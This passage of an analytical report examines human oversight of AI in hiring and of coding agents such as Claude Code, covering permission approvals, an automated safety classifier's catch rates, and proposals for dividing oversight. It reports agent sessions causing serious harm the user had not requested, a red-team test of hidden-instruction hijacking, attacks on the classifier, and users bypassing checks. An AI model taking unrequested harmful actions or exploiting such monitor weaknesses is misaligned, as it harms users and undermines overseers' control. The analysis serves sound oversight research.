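| Microsoft | "Appropriate human oversight" | Decisions with serious effects on a person's legal position, finances, job prospects or rights | Loss of access at Microsoft's discretion |

Of the four policies, only Anthropic's describes in general terms who the reviewer must be. OpenAI's requires the involvement of a licensed professional, but only for advice that legally requires a licence. None of the four sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors the reviewer should catch, and neither does Article 26.

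Anthropic also makes the qualified person responsible for the accuracy of whatever the customer delivers or decides. If a rejected applicant sues, the AI company can cite this clause, and the employer can blame the recruiter. The contract would then include what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where blame falls on a person who had little control over the system.

### What the companies can see

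An employer might send 400 applications to a model and get a ranking back. A recruiter might then read all the applications, or the employer's software might email 380 rejections within a minute. Either way, the next step happens on the employer's own computers, so the AI company's records could look the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that a system that seems to run by itself "may have human review downstream that we cannot observe".

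Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all monitor how people use their models, but monitoring works best for breaches that are visible in a request or an answer. Google's enforcement page lists only examples of this kind, such as fraud, non-consensual intimate images and attempts to bypass safety filters, and does not list missing human supervision. Neither that page nor any of the four policies contains data on how often anyone has broken the rules on human review, or an example of a customer that lost access for doing so.

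A customer therefore risks little by leaving out human review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access would cost an employer €200,000 and that the AI company detects one missing review process in 1,000. The expected loss from having no review process is €200. If the employer receives 10,000 applications a year and a recruiter spends five minutes on each, review takes about 830 hours. At €30 an hour, that costs €25,000.

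Developers had to register their applications with OpenAI until November 2022, when it replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, according to the change log in its policies. A company that reviews a hiring tool before launch can ask who will check its rankings, which it can't learn by monitoring the CVs sent to its model. Reviewing each application would be expensive with so many customers. But OpenAI still requires prior approval for national security and law enforcement uses and for reselling direct access to its models, so it evidently considers advance review practical in some cases.

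### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and may take hundreds of steps to carry out one instruction. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command that might do damage.

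Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reported an earlier figure of 93%. Like a low override rate, a high approval rate is ambiguous, and Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The two figures don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, but people do object when the question is worth their time.

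To find out whether users notice danger, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). These included 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The testers' refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

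The testers worked on a project set up for the study, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them, and they might have been more careful with their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check the default. The published results omit how many harmless commands either checker stopped. If testers refused those as often as ordinary users refuse requests, about 3% of the time, their d′ would be about 0.8, compared with 2.2 for the scrutinising checker in the first section. Even if working programmers do twice as well, asking for permission at every step is a poor safeguard.

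Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users tend to stop approving each step. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

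Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with people now watching the agent and stepping in when needed. The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users haven't stopped supervising the agent. But someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next request, and so has little need to interrupt it. Some increase would therefore follow from the change of settings alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which could lead to more interruptions.

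The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is that the agent was about to do something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. The data show that people supervise the agent's work, but they provide much less evidence about whether people catch the rare dangerous action.

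Watching is probably the better use of a programmer's attention, provided that somebody also examines the finished work, which does not always happen. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written changes that projects accepted in May and June 2026 and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer on record. The sample is small, and the person who started the agent may have read the change without leaving a record.

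Programmers also have an advantage over recruiters because they can run the code to see whether it works. When an agent sorts applications, the recruiter sees a list of names, and a bad list looks much like a good one. Anthropic itself warns that the change from approving to watching may be slower, or take a different form, where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The user therefore answers fewer questions, and those questions are more likely to be about doubtful actions. But nobody looks at the unsafe actions that the check wrongly allows,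 just as the reviewer in the previous section, who sees only the most doubtful cases, doesn't see the ones wrongly classed as safe.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests do not make people safe, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. In one part of the tests, an outside firm tried 720 times to hijack Claude with instructions hidden in material it would read, and never succeeded. Willison doubts that any such check could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal step in running a test.

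Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who works this way. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, checking in on three or four sessions at a time, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes through each review himself. This is close to real scrutiny because he focuses on work where a mistake would affect other people, though the example comes from Anthropic's own marketing.

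### A law written for systems that people can follow

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the EU AI Act is poorly suited to agents. The Act's approach to oversight depends on people being able to monitor a system and override it in time. Agents can act faster than anyone can read, they may pass work to other agents, and they reach decisions in ways that people understand poorly.

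A stop button is of limited use under these conditions. If a hiring agent sends five rejection emails a second and a recruiter needs 20 seconds to notice a problem, 100 people will have received a rejection by then, and the employer can't unsend those emails even if it restores its database. Gardhouse and colleagues add that engineers can restore an earlier state only if the agent's actions are reversible, and that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has foreseen what should trigger it.

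They also argue that Article 26 does not clearly oblige the deployer to carry out the more complex oversight measures that the provider specifies, which leaves a gap between the duties of the two. A regulator could reply that deployers must follow the provider's instructions. Nobody can settle this before the duties apply, and an employer that wants to do little can argue that Article 26 does not require those measures.

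In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. The person deploying the agent first writes down its rules, limits and values, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, and revises the rules. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. She would gain nothing from the agent if she approved every reply, but monthly totals alone would not show her that it had been curt with a student or revealed unpublished results.

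Such rules could require the hiring agent to pass every unfamiliar foreign qualification to a recruiter and to hold all rejections for 24 hours. This simple delay makes the stop button useful again, because a recruiter can reread a sample before any emails are sent.

Baum and colleagues hold that people who deploy an agent must answer for what it does even when they are not at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. This is a claim about moral responsibility and would not by itself give an applicant a right to compensation. They recognise that the arrangement can fail, for example because the rules are wrong, the agent does not comply, or the later inspection misses the problem. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested whether the arrangement improves outcomes. A written set of rules could also become a formality unless somebody uses planted applications to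 test whether the agent follows it.

Anthropic argues that it is too early for laws to prescribe particular forms of supervision, such as approval of every action, and that they should focus on whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company would benefit from such a law, because mandatory approvals would make its agents slower and less attractive. Its experiment nevertheless supports the claim that it is too early to prescribe particular forms of supervision. But a law based on people's ability to intervene would face the problem Bauer described, because an inspector cannot easily see whether somebody has that ability.

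### Bans, exclusions and workarounds

AI companies sometimes forbid a whole category of use. Anthropic does not let customers use its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice, even if a qualified person reviews them, though it can agree to different terms with some governments. This resembles banks' refusal to serve whole categories of customers, but moral objections to surveillance and automated punishment may explain it just as well as fear of blame.

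Employers' bans on AI are also difficult to interpret. Samsung barred staff from using generative AI tools on company devices in 2023, after employees had put confidential code into ChatGPT. Its concern was secrecy, so the ban is not evidence that oversight duties deter companies from using AI. When Apple held back several AI features from the EU in 2024, it blamed competition law. A survey that counts bans without recording the reasons would therefore overstate the deterrent effect of oversight duties. A company may also avoid AI because of cost or doubts about quality, and that may be a sensible decision.

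Since January 2026, standard clauses have also allowed American insurers to exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. Those policies usually don't cover hiring discrimination anyway, so the clauses matter more to a shop whose chatbot defames somebody than to an employer with a tool that ranks applicants. Insurers could do more good by offering cheaper cover to employers that can show the results of independent back-checks, which would reward real scrutiny instead of driving customers away from AI.

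Strict rules can also lead staff to work around them, and the best evidence comes from programming agents. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent requests likewise pushed users of OpenAI's agent towards looser settings, and that an automated reviewer cut the number of stops for human approval about 200-fold. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of approvals, were bypassing the checks altogether.

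These users were mostly choosing settings that the software offered, so the figures do not show how many people break an employer's rules. They do suggest that some staff would break a strict rule they found tedious. A complete ban could be worse. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot through a personal account despite the ban, the employer has no log to inspect and no overseer, because AI is not officially in use.

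### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

The developer's main advantage is that it sees many customers at once. For its study of agents, Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions that customers' systems had taken through its models. It estimated that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because the method tended to detect human involvement where there was none. No employer could have produced these figures, and few could have paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers.

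A developer can also fix a fault for all its customers at once. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automated check with synthetic examples and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. After Anthropic improved the check, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. If each customer had to find these weaknesses itself, most never would, and small firms would be the least likely to.

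The developer sees only fragments of what its customers do. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests from a customer's system belong to the same piece of work. A customer that deploys an agent in hiring knows its applicants and staff, and decides whether the agent can send rejections or only draft them. To monitor the agent more closely, the developer would have to read more of the customer's confidential material, including applicants' CVs.

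Like the deployer, the developer has a reason to ignore poor oversight, because it earns money from use. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that, with agents, a third company often builds a product on the developer's model and sells it to the deployer. Each of the three companies can assume that another has done the checking.

Developers and deployers could sensibly divide oversight according to what each can observe. The developer should keep the checks that are the same for every customer, such as blocking destructive commands and testing for hidden instructions, and publish their error rates. Anthropic's auto mode already moves some of this work from users back to the developer. The deployer should decide what the agent may do without asking, hold back irreversible actions, arrange back-checks of the results, and report errors to the developer.

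An AI company's contract could require customers who use its models for hiring to declare that use. Each year, the company could ask a few hundred of them, chosen at random, for their override logs and back-check results. This would cost far less than reviewing every app before launch, as OpenAI once did. Customers could lie about their use or invent the logs, but an employer that now faces a one-in-1,000 chance of detection would have more reason to appoint a reviewer who reads the job applications. An AI company that did this alone might lose customers to competitors that didn't, so regulators would probably have to require it of all AI companies.
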